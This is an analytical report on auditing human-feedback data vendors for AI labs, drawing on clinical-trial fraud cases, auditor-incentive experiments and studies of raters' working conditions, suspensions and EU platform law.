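On 6 May 2012 a former employee of GVK Biosciences, a contract research organisation (CRO) in Hyderabad, emailed regulators in several countries. He alleged that the company had replaced 14 people's blood results in a test of a generic blood pressure drug because the drug would have failed with the real ones. The Wire's *There's No Romance in this Story of Fudged Clinical Trials* tells the story. Its writer exposed fraud at Ranbaxy, another Indian drug company, so he has obvious sympathies, but he worked from French inspection reports he had obtained.

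The email led to a joint inspection, and the French regulator found the allegation highly credible. But the study was for the American market, so France could do little about it. French inspectors returned in May 2014 and found fabricated electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) in nine trials.

PharmAsia News' *U.S. FDA Cleared GVK Bio With Few Minor Observations* reports that a joint American, European and Dutch audit passed the same clinical unit. This result is compatible with the other team's damning one if the teams examined different records. But a drug company choosing a CRO would have drawn opposite conclusions depending on which report it read.

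The EMA's medicines committee reviewed more than 1,000 forms and strengths of medicines that GVK had tested. The agency explained in *GVK Biosciences* that the manipulation was so systematic, and involved so many staff, that it cast doubt on the site's other work.

### Synapse Labs: clean inspections as a defence

Spanish inspectors examined Synapse Labs, a contract research organisation in Pune, remotely in 2020 and 2022. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2024), more than 20 studies contained pairs of people whose blood levels of a drug rose and fell together almost exactly. Synapse accepted most of the findings but couldn't rule out that someone had intentionally misrepresented data.

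Several drug companies defended their studies, pointing out that European, British and American regulators had inspected Synapse extensively and found that it followed the rules. The companies' own monitors had been on site throughout and had raised no concerns about data integrity. Some companies had run software designed to find duplicated profiles, and it flagged only two studies. They also suggested that the people with matching profiles might be relatives with similar metabolisms.

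The committee rejected all these arguments. Relatives don't have identical blood levels hour after hour, and the earlier inspections did "not provide sufficient reassurance" because they might have missed serious violations. Companies could get a suspension lifted only by supplying new evidence of bioequivalence. EMA's *Synapse* records that the European Commission made the decision binding in May 2024, and that countries could postpone suspending a critical medicine for up to two years.

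More cases followed Synapse. FDA slides list six CROs that have been the subject of its data integrity notices since 2011, most recently Raptim Research in 2025. In a letter to Raptim, the agency explained that it had noticed nearly identical results from different studies of donated skin. It then told drug companies to repeat Raptim's laboratory studies wherever an approval depended on them (FDA, 2025).

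### What the audits caught

| Case | Who raised the alarm | How long the fault had run by then | What happened to the products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketek, Alabama site | PPD's monitors, then a routine FDA inspection | Three months for the monitors, eleven for the FDA | Approved in 2004, then restricted in 2007 |
| Cetero | An employee | About four years | About 100 drugs affected; the FDA withdrew none and Europe seven |
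| GVK | A former employee, then French inspectors | At least five years | About 300 forms and strengths stayed on sale; about 700 lacked other data and faced suspension unless critical to patients |
| Synapse | Spanish inspectors | Seven years from the earliest suspect study | Over 400 medicines reviewed and most suspended or refused |

Insiders started two of the four investigations. Inspectors found the duplicated profiles at Synapse and the electrocardiograms at GVK, though they might not have returned to Hyderabad without the earlier email. No sponsor's audit stopped the misconduct in any of the cases. The Aventis auditor came closest, but by then the site had enrolled 327 of its 407 patients.

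Four cases can't establish a detection rate, and the sample is biased against audits. If a sponsor's auditor catches a CRO inventing data and the sponsor takes its business elsewhere, the audit report stays confidential and nobody writes about the case. The European and American agencies reported no sign that medicines tested by Cetero, GVK or Synapse had harmed patients. This is somewhat reassuring, although the EMA noted that routine side-effect reports may not reveal that a generic copy is slightly too weak.

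The cases do establish that a clean audit is weak evidence. Suppose one CRO in ten fabricates data, and an audit catches a fabricator one time in three. After a clean audit, the chance that the CRO is a fabricator is

$$\frac{0.1 \times \tfrac{2}{3}}{0.1 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.9} \approx 6.9\%$$

so it has fallen by less than a third. Three clean audits would bring it down to 3.2% if each had a fresh chance of catching the fraud. If all three teams read the same tidy files, the second and third audits add almost nothing. A vendor that shows a lab ten clean reports may only have shown that ten auditors asked for the same folder.

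### An auditor chosen and paid by the factory

Those auditors and inspectors either missed problems because they saw too little, or found problems that nobody acted on. An auditor can also have a financial reason to find no problems.

The best evidence comes from pollution control in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The law there required many factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative and described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

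Their two-year experiment covered 473 factories. About half, picked at random, kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if the repeat measurements confirmed their readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Independent measurements put the true share at 59%. Auditors' reported readings bunched just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors falsified them to show that factories complied. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest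 cuts.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. This makes it hard to blame the less truthful reports under the old one on a few dishonest firms. The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat checks because the same factories got all three, so a buyer that copies only one of them can't count on the full benefit.

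There is weaker evidence of the same pattern in factory inspections for Western brands. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, when one of them had visited the factory before, and when they had less training. The study did not randomly assign who paid, so factories that paid for their own audits may have differed in other ways.

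In August 2012 auditors certified a clothing factory in Karachi under a labour standard called SA8000. Weeks later a fire there killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped by barred windows and locked exits.

The accounting scholar Michael Power offered a broader explanation in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can't repeat all the work of a large organisation, so they check its system of controls instead. The organisation then learns to produce the documents that auditors look for. Power called the result a ritual of verification, which reassures everyone whether or not the underlying work is any good. The memos in the Ketek study fit this description well, because a visitor who counted them would have seen a site whose problems were thoroughly documented.

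Power's criticism applies best to audits that check only paperwork. In Gujarat, engineers repeated the measurements at the chimneys, and the auditors' behaviour changed. The equivalent for feedback data is to judge the pairs again.

### Who audits data vendors now

With no regulator to inspect vendors, any audit is up to the labs, and neither side publishes the results. Outsiders mostly see security certificates.

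The two most common outside audits are for ISO/IEC 27001 certification and SOC 2 reports. ISO/IEC 27001 certification means that a company has a system for managing information security. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over several months. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company may add other subjects, including "processing integrity", meaning whether its systems process data completely and accurately.

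These certificates have some value, given the leaked Google manuals and the breach at Mercor, but they don't show whether R-2081 ever managed a block of flats. Even a report on processing integrity could be favourable when raters chose their answers by coin toss, provided the software stored those answers accurately. The vendor also chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did.

The ISO/IEC 5259 series, most of which appeared in 2024, covers data quality for analytics and machine learning. Part 2 defines measures of quality, Part 3 sets requirements for managing it, and Part 4 describes a process that includes labelling. An outside body could certify a vendor against Part 3, and a lab could ask for this. The certificate would confirm that the vendor sets quality targets and checks its work against them, but not that a particular lot came from careful people, because under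 a management standard, the vendor and its customer decide what counts as good enough.

An outside auditor hired by a lab could also examine the lab's suppliers. The procedure for accepting bought data is an internal control, so the auditor could reasonably ask how the lab knows who its raters are. To inspect a vendor's premises, though, the auditor would need a right of access in the lab's contract with that vendor. A lab that picks its own auditor would also be repeating the arrangement that worked poorly in Gujarat.

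### What a vendor audit would involve

Feedback data can be audited by people whom the vendor neither chooses nor pays. Ideally, several labs that use the same vendor would contribute to a fund for these audits. An administrator would pick an auditor at random from an approved list, pay a fixed fee, and have a second auditor repeat a fifth of the work. Each lab's instructions and answers would stay confidential, and the labs would share only the findings about the vendor. If competing labs can't agree on this, one lab can hire the auditor itself.

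An auditor who is independent of the vendor can still be influenced by the lab. The drug company Aventis had strong reasons to want its study finished, and people waiting for a model's next batch of data are in a similar position. The auditor should therefore report to someone at the lab who doesn't depend on the delivery.

The audit's central test is an unannounced re-rating. After the vendor has delivered a lot, the auditor draws pairs from it at random and gives them to careful raters recruited elsewhere, who don't see the original verdicts. Suppose careful people agree with one another on 73% of pairs, as OpenAI's raters did. If the vendor's raters really judged a share θ of the pairs and tossed a coin on the rest, the new verdicts should match theirs with probability

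$$0.5 + 0.23\,\theta$$

A match of 68% would suggest that θ is about 0.78. If the 73% is treated as known, the margin of error on θ is about 20 percentage points either way with 400 pairs and about ten with 1,600. At R-2081's pace of 2 minutes 10 seconds a pair, 1,600 pairs take about 58 hours, which at $85 an hour costs roughly $4,900, or about 1% of a $500,000 order. Having a second person judge each pair, to measure the 73% afresh, would double the cost.

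Re-rating won't expose raters who copied a good chatbot, and it can't show who the raters were. To check either, the auditor needs the vendor's source records, including vetting files and payments. Payments deserve particular attention because the scheme on Mercor's Anthropic account was reportedly discovered through financial records. The auditor can inspect names and bank details on the vendor's premises and identify raters to the lab only by code.

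An invented audit of the lift notices might produce these results:

| Test | Result | What the auditor does next |
|---|---|---|
| Trace 60 delivered rows to their source records | All 60 match | Nothing |
| Contact the past employers of 30 raters | 27 confirm; three have never heard of the rater | Checks everyone the same recruiter approved |
| Match payments to ratings | Two rater codes share a bank account | Calls both raters without warning |
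| Ask for the work that reviewers rejected in week 3 | The vendor has none on file | Interviews the reviewers |
| Enrol a test rater with a false CV who clicks at random | Suspended after 11 days and 900 ratings | Looks for other accounts with the same pattern |

The fourth test, drawn from the Cetero case, is whether a vendor's files show any rejected work. Cetero's spotless files should have made people suspicious earlier. Any vendor handling thousands of judgements a week will reject some of them, so a vendor with no rejects has probably stopped checking or discarded the evidence.

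The fifth test would be the most revealing because it shows whether the vendor's controls work against a known cheat. The contract has to permit the test in advance without giving its date, and the auditor must tell the lab which labels to remove. In this example, the vendor caught the impostor only after 900 worthless ratings, which is more useful for a lab to know than whether the vendor has a written policy on impostors.

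A buyer may be able to afford only one visit during a six-week contract, and a small buyer may not be able to insist on any. The small buyer can still re-rate the lot, since it needs nothing else from the vendor to do so. A buyer that can send an auditor should have them speak to raters without a manager listening. Employees at Cetero and GVK told regulators where to look, and a rater is much more likely than a visitor to know that half the team is using the same chatbot.

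## Working conditions and their effect on the data

A rater who knows that half the team is using the same chatbot for their work may have good reasons to keep quiet. Reporting it could stop the project and everyone's pay, and the rater may not know which company receives the labels. Sociologists have studied people in this position since the 1960s, and one of them began by studying research assistants.

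### Hired hands

Julius Roth's 1966 article "Hired Hand Research" describes people who collect data for someone else's study. In one of his examples, a team of coders turned patients' interactions into numerical codes and entered a question mark for anything they couldn't hear. As the work grew more tedious, they entered more question marks. Every two months they were tested on whether they agreed with one another. They thought the categories were arbitrary, so they conspired to produce a reliability figure of 0.70 on the tests, which kept the study going.

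Roth defined a hired hand as someone who feels no stake in the research and just turns in results that will pass inspection. He compared such people to factory workers who agree among themselves how much to produce, and he didn't think they were unusually dishonest. He expected the same behaviour wherever researchers hand out dull tasks and keep the interesting work for themselves.

Roth's evidence was a few confessions, which can't show how common the behaviour is, but survey researchers still worry about it. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Data Falsification Task Force Report* (2022) covers ways to catch falsified interviews, both by reviewing how the interview took place and by testing the finished data. For a lab, the most worrying detail in Roth's article is the 0.70 figure. If a vendor keeps or drops raters according to how often they agree, the raters have a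 reason to agree however they can, and the lab will see a good agreement figure.

In a 2013 experiment that tested part of Roth's idea, Dana Chandler and Adam Kapelner hired about 2,500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label medical images. They told one group that it was marking tumour cells to help researchers, told a second group nothing about the purpose, and told a third that its work would be thrown away. The first group labelled more images than the second, with no clear difference in quality. The third group labelled as many images as the second, but the quality was lower.

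A lab that hides its name from raters may not lose much accuracy. The greater risk is that raters will decide the work is pointless, as they easily might after a project has stopped and restarted three times. A lab can explain what the labels are for without revealing its name.

Staff in drug trials often have little say in the study either. For *Medical Research for Hire* (2009), the sociologist Jill Fisher interviewed doctors, coordinators and others at American clinics that run trials for drug companies. The companies write the protocol, and coordinators, who are often nurses, do most of the daily work. On Roth's account they should be classic hired hands, but Fisher found that many felt responsible for their patients and were committed to the job. Dyson and Dyson (2014) applied Roth's idea to English midwives who collected data for a study of antenatal screening, and needed three types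 to describe them: repairers, refractors and resisters. Evidently, not everyone without a stake in the research responds by slacking.

A coordinator's sense of duty comes partly from meeting the patient. R-2081 will never meet a tenant who reads the model's notice about the lift, and may feel some hostility towards the model. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that one contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, said they wanted to sabotage the training and either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. This is one anonymous account, but better instructions wouldn't fix the problem it describes.

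### Categories imposed from above

Many of the best studies of data work come from fieldwork inside the companies that do it. In 2020 Milagros Miceli and colleagues reported on several weeks of fieldwork at two image-labelling firms. They found that the labellers' own opinions had little effect on the labels, because the client chose the categories and managers settled doubtful cases by asking what the client would want. Earlier research had mostly blamed biased labels on the labellers' opinions.

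In 2022, Miceli and Julian Posada followed this with a larger study of three platforms operating in Venezuela and a company in Argentina. They analysed 210 instruction documents and interviewed 55 workers, managers and clients. The instructions presented the client's view of the world as fact, and workers who badly needed the income tended to follow them rather than argue.

A lab is entitled to impose its categories if it wants its own rules applied. The problem comes when a rater can see that the categories don't fit but has no safe way to say so. Suppose the form for the lift notices asks only about politeness and clarity. R-2081 notices the invented cable, has nowhere to report it, and chooses the kinder notice as instructed. The label follows the instructions but is useless for teaching the model not to make things up. Interviews are good evidence that this happens, but they can't show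 how many labels it affects.

Workers are also hard for the client to see. *Ghost Work* (2019), by the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri, describes a workforce that companies often hide on purpose so that customers believe they are dealing with software. An engineer who sends tasks to a platform and gets labels back without seeing the workers can't easily tell whether bad labels come from a confusing instruction or a careless worker.

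Workers are also not always as isolated from one another as the software suggests. Suri, Gray and two colleagues asked more than 10,000 people on Mechanical Turk whom they communicated with. Many worked alone, but the rest formed a substantial network, partly through online forums. Workers in such a network can get help with a bad instruction, which probably improves the data. But if two raters discuss a pair of responses, their ratings are no longer independent.

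The engineers have little incentive to investigate. Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 people building AI for uses such as health and farming in India, Africa and the United States. They reported in 2021 that 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", a data problem that caused further trouble downstream, often long afterwards. Careers and publications depended on models, and one practitioner remarked that everyone wants to do the model work and not the data work, which gave the paper its title.

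In a second study, Sambasivan and Rajesh Veeraraghavan interviewed 68 developers who relied on nurses, farmers and other field workers to collect data. Developers described these workers as lazy, corrupt or non-compliant, and responded with surveillance and gamification. The descriptions may sometimes have been accurate, but a developer who assumes workers are at fault will respond to every bad label with more monitoring, even when the form caused the error.

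### Deadlines and unpaid minutes

Figures on American raters come mainly from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity published in September 2025 (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025). They surveyed 160 data workers, recruited through social media and worker networks, and interviewed 15 of them. Their questionnaire, the *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, gave one of its aims as supporting organisations that build worker power, which probably attracted people with grievances. The percentages therefore describe these 160 people, not raters in general.

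They also describe lower-paid work. The largest groups of workers were at Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize, and the median wage was $15 an hour.

Of the respondents, 69% had a target time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A Telus rater gave the example of having five minutes to check a three-hour video. Someone who took ten minutes would be paid for only five, so the $14 an hour that other Telus workers reported would fall to $7 an hour for that task. A former worker on Outlier, Scale's platform, described tasks that expired after an hour and then paid nothing.

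These rules affect the data in ways that don't appear in a time log. A rater with five minutes for an essay-length answer has to judge it by what is quickly visible, such as length and headings. More than 60% of respondents at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because the time target was too short. If raters skip the longest answers, the delivered batch will contain too few of them, or only verdicts from raters who rushed.

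"Stumpers", tasks in which a worker tries to make a model fail, create a different temptation. The Outlier worker had two hours to do this and earned nothing if the model didn't fail. A worker who is running out of time may start to see an ordinary answer as a failure.

The expert marketplaces pay far more but seem to have similar problems with time. One retail expert told Dzieza that Mercor cut the target time for her task from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software, asked two chatbots to help her write a prompt that would defeat them, and used another to make the result sound human. Chris, a television producer, saw colleagues mention in the group chat that they had gone over the target, and the next day they were gone. He began switching off the monitoring software, Insightful, while he read the instructions, and worked unpaid whenever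 he ran over.

If Chris's colleagues do the same, the time records wrongly show a task taking three and a half hours when it took six. A manager who trusts them may conclude that the target allows too much time and cut it again. The software can also deduct time it classifies as unproductive, which gives people a reason to keep typing when they should be thinking.

The labs contribute to this pressure. Dzieza's sources describe a cycle in which a lab receives a batch, pauses the work to see how the data affects its model, and returns with changed instructions. The new tasks take longer, so the vendor's quoted price becomes too low, and the vendor cuts pay or tells people to hurry. Something similar seems to have happened to Katya, a writer who had been enjoying a Mercor project. It stopped two days after she joined and ended a few days later. Mercor next offered her work at 6.30 on a Sunday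 evening, with a training call 45 minutes later. Mercor told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time and that many complainants had expected a full-time job.

Experiments only partly support the idea that time limits make labels worse. In 2016 Eddy Maddalena and colleagues varied how long crowd workers had to judge whether a document answered a search query. Time limits improved the judgements, which were best with 25 to 30 seconds per document. A modest limit may help workers concentrate. The same benefit is unlikely with a limit as severe as five minutes for a three-hour video, but the result means that labs should test their limits rather than simply abolish them.

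Experiments suggest that how a vendor pays workers matters, as well as how much. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reported in 2009 that paying people on Mechanical Turk more per task led them to do more tasks but didn't improve the quality of their work. In 2015 Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues found that bonuses for quality improved work such as proofreading, where extra effort finds extra errors, but didn't help where effort made little difference. Comparing the lift notices is more like proofreading, because a rater might notice the cable on a second reading.

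A flat fee per task rewards speed. At $3 a pair, a rater working at R-2081's pace of 2 minutes 10 seconds earns about $83 an hour, while one who skims each pair in 30 seconds earns $360. Cetero's chemists, who earned more by fitting in more test runs, show where this can lead even in a regulated laboratory. There is good evidence that payment rules change what people do, but much weaker evidence that low pay alone produces bad labels. The experiments used small online tasks, and none followed professionals through weeks of work at expert rates.

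### Guessing what the reviewer wants

Of the union's respondents, 14% found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, 50% found them somewhat unclear, and 36% very unclear. A GlobalLogic worker had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that didn't cover many of the answers she rated. On Outlier, a reviewer who knew nothing about business marked down a business specialist's work. When the specialist appealed, managers advised doing more tasks to raise the average.

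Suppose R-2081 prefers notice B but thinks there is a 70% chance that the reviewer prefers A. Choosing A is the safer way to keep the job. If other raters reason the same way, their choices will match the reviewer's and one another's, and the vendor's quality figures will improve. The lab will have paid for the judgment of 40 property managers but received their guesses about one reviewer's preferences. No study in this field measures how often raters do this, although Roth's coders did it when they aimed for 0.70.

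Poor training adds to the guessing. The report's headline figure is that 87% of respondents regularly receive tasks they aren't trained for, but that seems to count everyone who didn't answer "never". In the detailed answers, 46% said it happened at least several times a week. The report also describes 31% as "nearly a quarter", so either the number or the description is wrong. An AI fact checker in Florida guessed that bad instructions cause 75% of unusable work, though managers would probably give a different number.

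Instructions can even tell raters to get answers from an AI model, which other projects dismiss people for doing. Andrew Lauzon, who rated Google's models for GlobalLogic, recalled managers telling raters to ask Gemini, Google's own model, when they didn't know something, and to move on after five minutes. Labels made this way may repeat Gemini's mistakes, even though they look like human checks on it.

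On projects for OpenAI, by contrast, Cox found that using a chatbot is the quickest way to lose the job. One contractor said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. An internal document tells reviewers to look for an overall pattern and to avoid detection software because it is unreliable. It also tells them not to explain to a rater why they suspect AI, since that would help cheats hide. Reviewers watch for signs such as repetitive words, certain punctuation and very fast work.

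This secrecy is reasonable against raters who paste in chatbot text, but a quick, experienced rater who writes formally shows the same signs. Unless someone tells that rater what went wrong, they will probably learn to work more slowly and use fewer dashes.

### Suspensions and silence

One of the Scale spreadsheets that Business Insider found in 2025 listed nearly 1,000 contractors whom Scale had "mistakenly banned". The list is the best public evidence that vendors remove honest raters in large numbers, because Scale made it for its own use. Calculating an error rate would require the total number of bans, and the list includes only the mistakes that Scale noticed.

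Whether anyone reviews a worker's suspension can depend on luck. One Outlier worker lost access for three months for supposedly breaking community guidelines, and email support sent what looked like a template reply. The worker regained access only after writing a friendly goodbye to a manager, who took up the case. In the union's survey, 31% of respondents had experienced a suspension, and 88% of those workers were not paid during it. On DataAnnotation, Surge's platform, workers often learn they have lost access when they find their task list empty. When this happened to one Texan, the support button had also stopped working.

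A mistaken ban deprives the lab of a careful rater. It also gives everyone who hears about it a reason to avoid attracting attention, so sensible raters won't ask awkward questions about the instructions or report colleagues. Confidentiality rules also discourage raters from speaking up. According to Dzieza, some are so afraid of breaking these rules that they invent code names for the projects' code names. When Mercor moved thousands of people to a cheaper version of their project, it removed the help channels and stopped them from messaging one another, just when everyone had questions.

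Raters who speak up publicly can lose their jobs. In May 2023 Ed Stackhouse, who rated Google's results for the vendor Appen, wrote to Congress that time pressure could make Google's chatbot faulty and dangerous. Appen soon dismissed him and several colleagues, citing business conditions, and later took them back. The AI Now Institute's *America already has an AI underclass* quotes the institute's researcher Sarah Myers West, who sees the episode as part of a pattern of "very swift retaliation" by technology companies. Whatever Appen's motive, other raters saw a colleague dismissed after he reported a possible fault in the data.

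The best evidence that fear suppresses reports comes from hospitals. In a 1996 study of eight nursing units, Amy Edmondson found that the better-run units recorded more medication errors, contrary to her expectation, apparently because their nurses weren't afraid to mention mistakes. The sample was tiny and the study didn't assign managers at random, but later research on speaking up at work broadly supports the finding. A lab therefore shouldn't take a lack of reports from a vendor's raters as a sign that there are no problems.

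### Paying for questions and protecting the people who ask

Under Good Clinical Practice, a sponsor should have medical experts available to advise on questions during a trial. An investigator who doesn't understand the protocol can therefore ask the company that wrote it, whereas R-2081 can ask only the vendor and may lose paid time by doing so.

The cheapest control is therefore to pay raters for the time they spend asking questions. If the lab pays 40 raters for half an hour a week over six weeks, at $85 an hour, it spends $10,200, about 2% of a $500,000 contract. Someone at the lab should answer each question within a working day and send the answer to every rater, so that they all apply the same rule. If R-2081 had asked in the first week whether an invented cable counts against a notice, the lab could have written its rule two weeks earlier. When the rule changes, the vendor should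 time a few careful raters on the new task before setting a target, and the lab should pay for the extra minutes.

Raters also need a way to report problems without going through the vendor, since some faults are the vendor's own. A lab that wants to stay anonymous can use an outside firm. The rating software would show a link and a lot number, and the firm would forward reports to the right lab without the rater's name. The confidentiality agreement has to allow this explicitly. Some people will use the channel to complain about their pay or denounce a rival, so the lab should check the data before it accuses anyone. If only three pharmacists worked on a lot, the vendor could guess who wrote in, and the lab may do better to wait and raise the matter in a routine audit.

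Raters should have a chance to answer before they lose the work. Gold questions flag plenty of honest people by chance, and so do reviewers with a list of suspicious punctuation. A fair procedure might have four steps:

1. The vendor stops sending the rater new tasks, keeps the disputed labels out of the next lot, and goes on paying the rater's usual hours for up to two days.
2. It tells the rater which pairs are in question, but doesn't have to reveal what made it suspicious.
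3. Someone who didn't raise the suspicion calls the rater and asks for the reasoning behind three of those pairs.
4. That person decides and records the reason where the lab can read it.

Hearing an appeal before suspending an account gives a cheat two extra days, but the cheat can't do any more damage to the data while the labels are held back. At four hours a day and $85 an hour, those two days cost $680 in pay per case. If an account is stolen or has been in use for 30 hours without a break, the vendor can reasonably suspend it first and hear the appeal afterwards.

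A promise not to retaliate is hard to enforce, because a vendor can simply stop offering someone work. The lab could require the vendor to explain any suspension or sharp drop in tasks that occurs within 90 days of a worker's report. The outside firm would have to match these changes against the reports, since only it knows who reported. American labour law offers little help, because it protects employees who act together over their conditions, as Stackhouse's colleagues did, but not independent contractors, and most of Mercor's experts are contractors.

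Auditors would learn more if raters had a say in the audit. The Fair Food Program, which began on Florida tomato farms, shows how this can work. Its auditors interview a large share of a farm's workers, workers can make complaints on a 24-hour line, and the big buyers stop purchasing from farms the programme has suspended. *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), from the German development agency GIZ, recommends mechanisms to give data workers a collective voice too. Raters on a six-week contract will hardly have time to form a union, so a lab could instead choose two of them by lot, pay them for their time, and have them suggest questions to the auditor and read the findings in confidence.

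Unions can get some protections directly. Workers who write help pages for Google through Accenture negotiated a contract in 2024 that bans software that monitors keystrokes and mouse movements and gives them 30 days' notice of layoffs.

None of these controls is backed by good experimental evidence from feedback work. A large vendor could produce some at low cost. It could give a randomly chosen half of its raters paid time to ask questions, then have outsiders re-judge a sample of pairs from both groups without knowing which group each pair came from.

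### The Partnership on AI's questions for vendors

*Data Enrichment Vendor Engagement Guidance*, a draft that the Partnership on AI issued for public comment, lists questions, many of them good, for labs to ask data vendors before, during and after a project. The Partnership is a non-profit whose members include large AI developers. A lab following the guidance would ask whether paid time includes reading the instructions, whether the vendor ever withholds wages, whether workers can report problems to a third party, and how many people the vendor dismissed in the past year. It would also review the number of raters' questions every week.

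The draft doesn't specify which answers are acceptable or what proof a vendor should provide. A vendor could truthfully say that raters can ask questions in a chat channel, then delete the channel the next month. The draft also has no question about suspensions or appeals, so a vendor with a thousand mistaken bans could answer every question without mentioning them. A lab can fix this by requesting the number of suspensions, appeals and reinstatements for each lot.

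Partnership on AI writes, in a post introducing its draft *Protecting AI’s Essential Workers*, that workers' well-being directly affects data quality. The experiments on pay and purpose support the narrower claim that particular rules and messages change particular kinds of work. There are good reasons to treat raters decently even where it doesn't affect the labels.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity complain that no major technology company has put this kind of recommendation into practice. That may be slightly too harsh, since DeepMind and the Partnership published a case study in 2022 on applying the Partnership's earlier guidelines. But they wrote it themselves, and outsiders can't see how DeepMind's vendors treat raters now.

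### Suspension under European law

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, makes some of these protections compulsory. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. If an automated system made or supported the decision, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Platforms must also let workers contact one another privately, which would make it hard to repeat what Mercor did to its group chat.

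The directive includes work done entirely online, although most coverage of it is about couriers and drivers, and these rules protect the self-employed as well as employees. They apply to work performed in the EU even if the platform is based elsewhere. Outlier would probably count as a platform because it uses automated systems to organise paid work by individuals, but a managed service that employs its raters and supervises them in an office might not. Europe has a sizeable data workforce. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* reports that one survey, distributed as a paid task on several platforms, drew more than 5,000 data workers, many of them highly educated.

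Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Stawiska reported on 3 December that all but four had missed the deadline (*Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, 2026). Haász identifies the four as Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania (*Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, 2026, in Hungarian). About half of the countries without a law on 1 December were debating one, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026).

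A rater generally can't enforce an EU directive against a private company until the rater's country has passed a law to implement it. Of the four countries where noyb filed its complaints about Outlier, only Italy has done so. Raters elsewhere in the EU can already invoke the GDPR, which restricts important decisions made by software alone. In 2023 a Dutch appeal court used it to side with Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed. But a vendor can argue that a reviewer looked at the case, and a hurried glance might make that argument plausible.

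The directive also does more to protect raters than to improve the data. It entitles a suspended rater to a reason and a reply, but the rater may already have gone two weeks without work, and the lab learns nothing about the disputed labels. A lab that wants an answer before the next lot arrives has to write a shorter procedure into its contract, which can also cover raters in Nairobi and Texas.

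## Correction, disclosure and penalties after a fault

Suppose a lab learns in June that five of the raters who judged the week 3 lot copied their choices from the same chatbot. The lab trained a model on that lot in February and put it on sale in April, so it's too late to send the lot back. The lab has to find out why the copying happened, which models it affected and whether to repair them. It also has to decide whom to tell, and the law barely restricts that choice.

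### What a sponsor does after a fault

Drug trials have a set procedure, in section 3.12 of the European Medicines Agency's edition of Good Clinical Practice. The response should be in proportion to the fault, so a form signed in the wrong place may need only a reminder. A fault that could significantly affect participants' safety or the reliability of the results calls for much more. Suppose one clinic in the blood pressure trial has been using cuffs that are too small for many of its patients, which makes their readings too high:

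| Step | At this clinic |
|---|---|
| Find the root cause | The clinic's supplier had run out of large cuffs, and nobody told the CRO |
| Correct the fault | The sponsor sends large cuffs, and its statisticians analyse the results with and without the affected readings |
| Prevent a repeat | The CRO checks the cuffs at every other clinic |
| Confirm that this worked | A month later, a monitor watches the nurse take readings |
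| Notify | If the fault is likely to have a significant effect on safety or results, the sponsor tells the regulator, the ethics committee or both, as the law requires |
| Consider termination | If the clinic goes on using small cuffs, the sponsor considers dropping it from the trial |

The first step matters most, because if the sponsor had blamed the nurse and retrained her, the next nurse would have used the same cuffs. A sponsor can also terminate a contractor such as the CRO. If it does, it should promptly report the serious fault to the authorities and limit the damage to patients and results.

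The standard also covers recalls of the trial drug. Under clause 3.15.3, the sponsor records where it ships the drug and what happens to it afterwards, and has a process for getting it back. If a batch of tablets turns out to be too weak, the sponsor can look up which clinics received it.

### Which models used the lot

A lab needs the same kind of record for each lot of labels, but labels are harder to trace than tablets. In this example, the lab used the week 3 labels only to train a reward model, which then scored the chatbot's answers. An engineer who searched only for training runs that opened the week 3 file would find the reward model but miss the chatbot, which is the product on sale.

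The effect can spread further when labs build new models from old ones. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names seven models based on Gemini 3 Pro, and Google also used Gemini 3 models to generate synthetic training data. The document doesn't explain how much of Gemini 3 Pro's feedback training carries over to the seven models, so only Google could trace a bad lot of feedback data through them.

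Labs also alter data between delivery and training. They filter out some records, drop near-duplicates and give others extra weight. An engineering blog post, tianpan.co's *The Feedback Provenance Gap*, recommends storing the version of each of these steps with every training run. It asserts without evidence that most teams don't do this, but the advice is sound. An invented register for the lift notices might read:

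| Model | Made from | Pairs from week 3 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 7 | Weeks 1 to 6, filter version 12 | 9,400 of 57,000 | In use |
| Chatbot 4 | Training against reward model 7 | None directly | On sale since April |
| Chatbot 4 Mini | Answers written by Chatbot 4 | None directly | On sale since May |
| Reward model 8 | New pairs, some labelled by reward model 7 | None directly | In testing |

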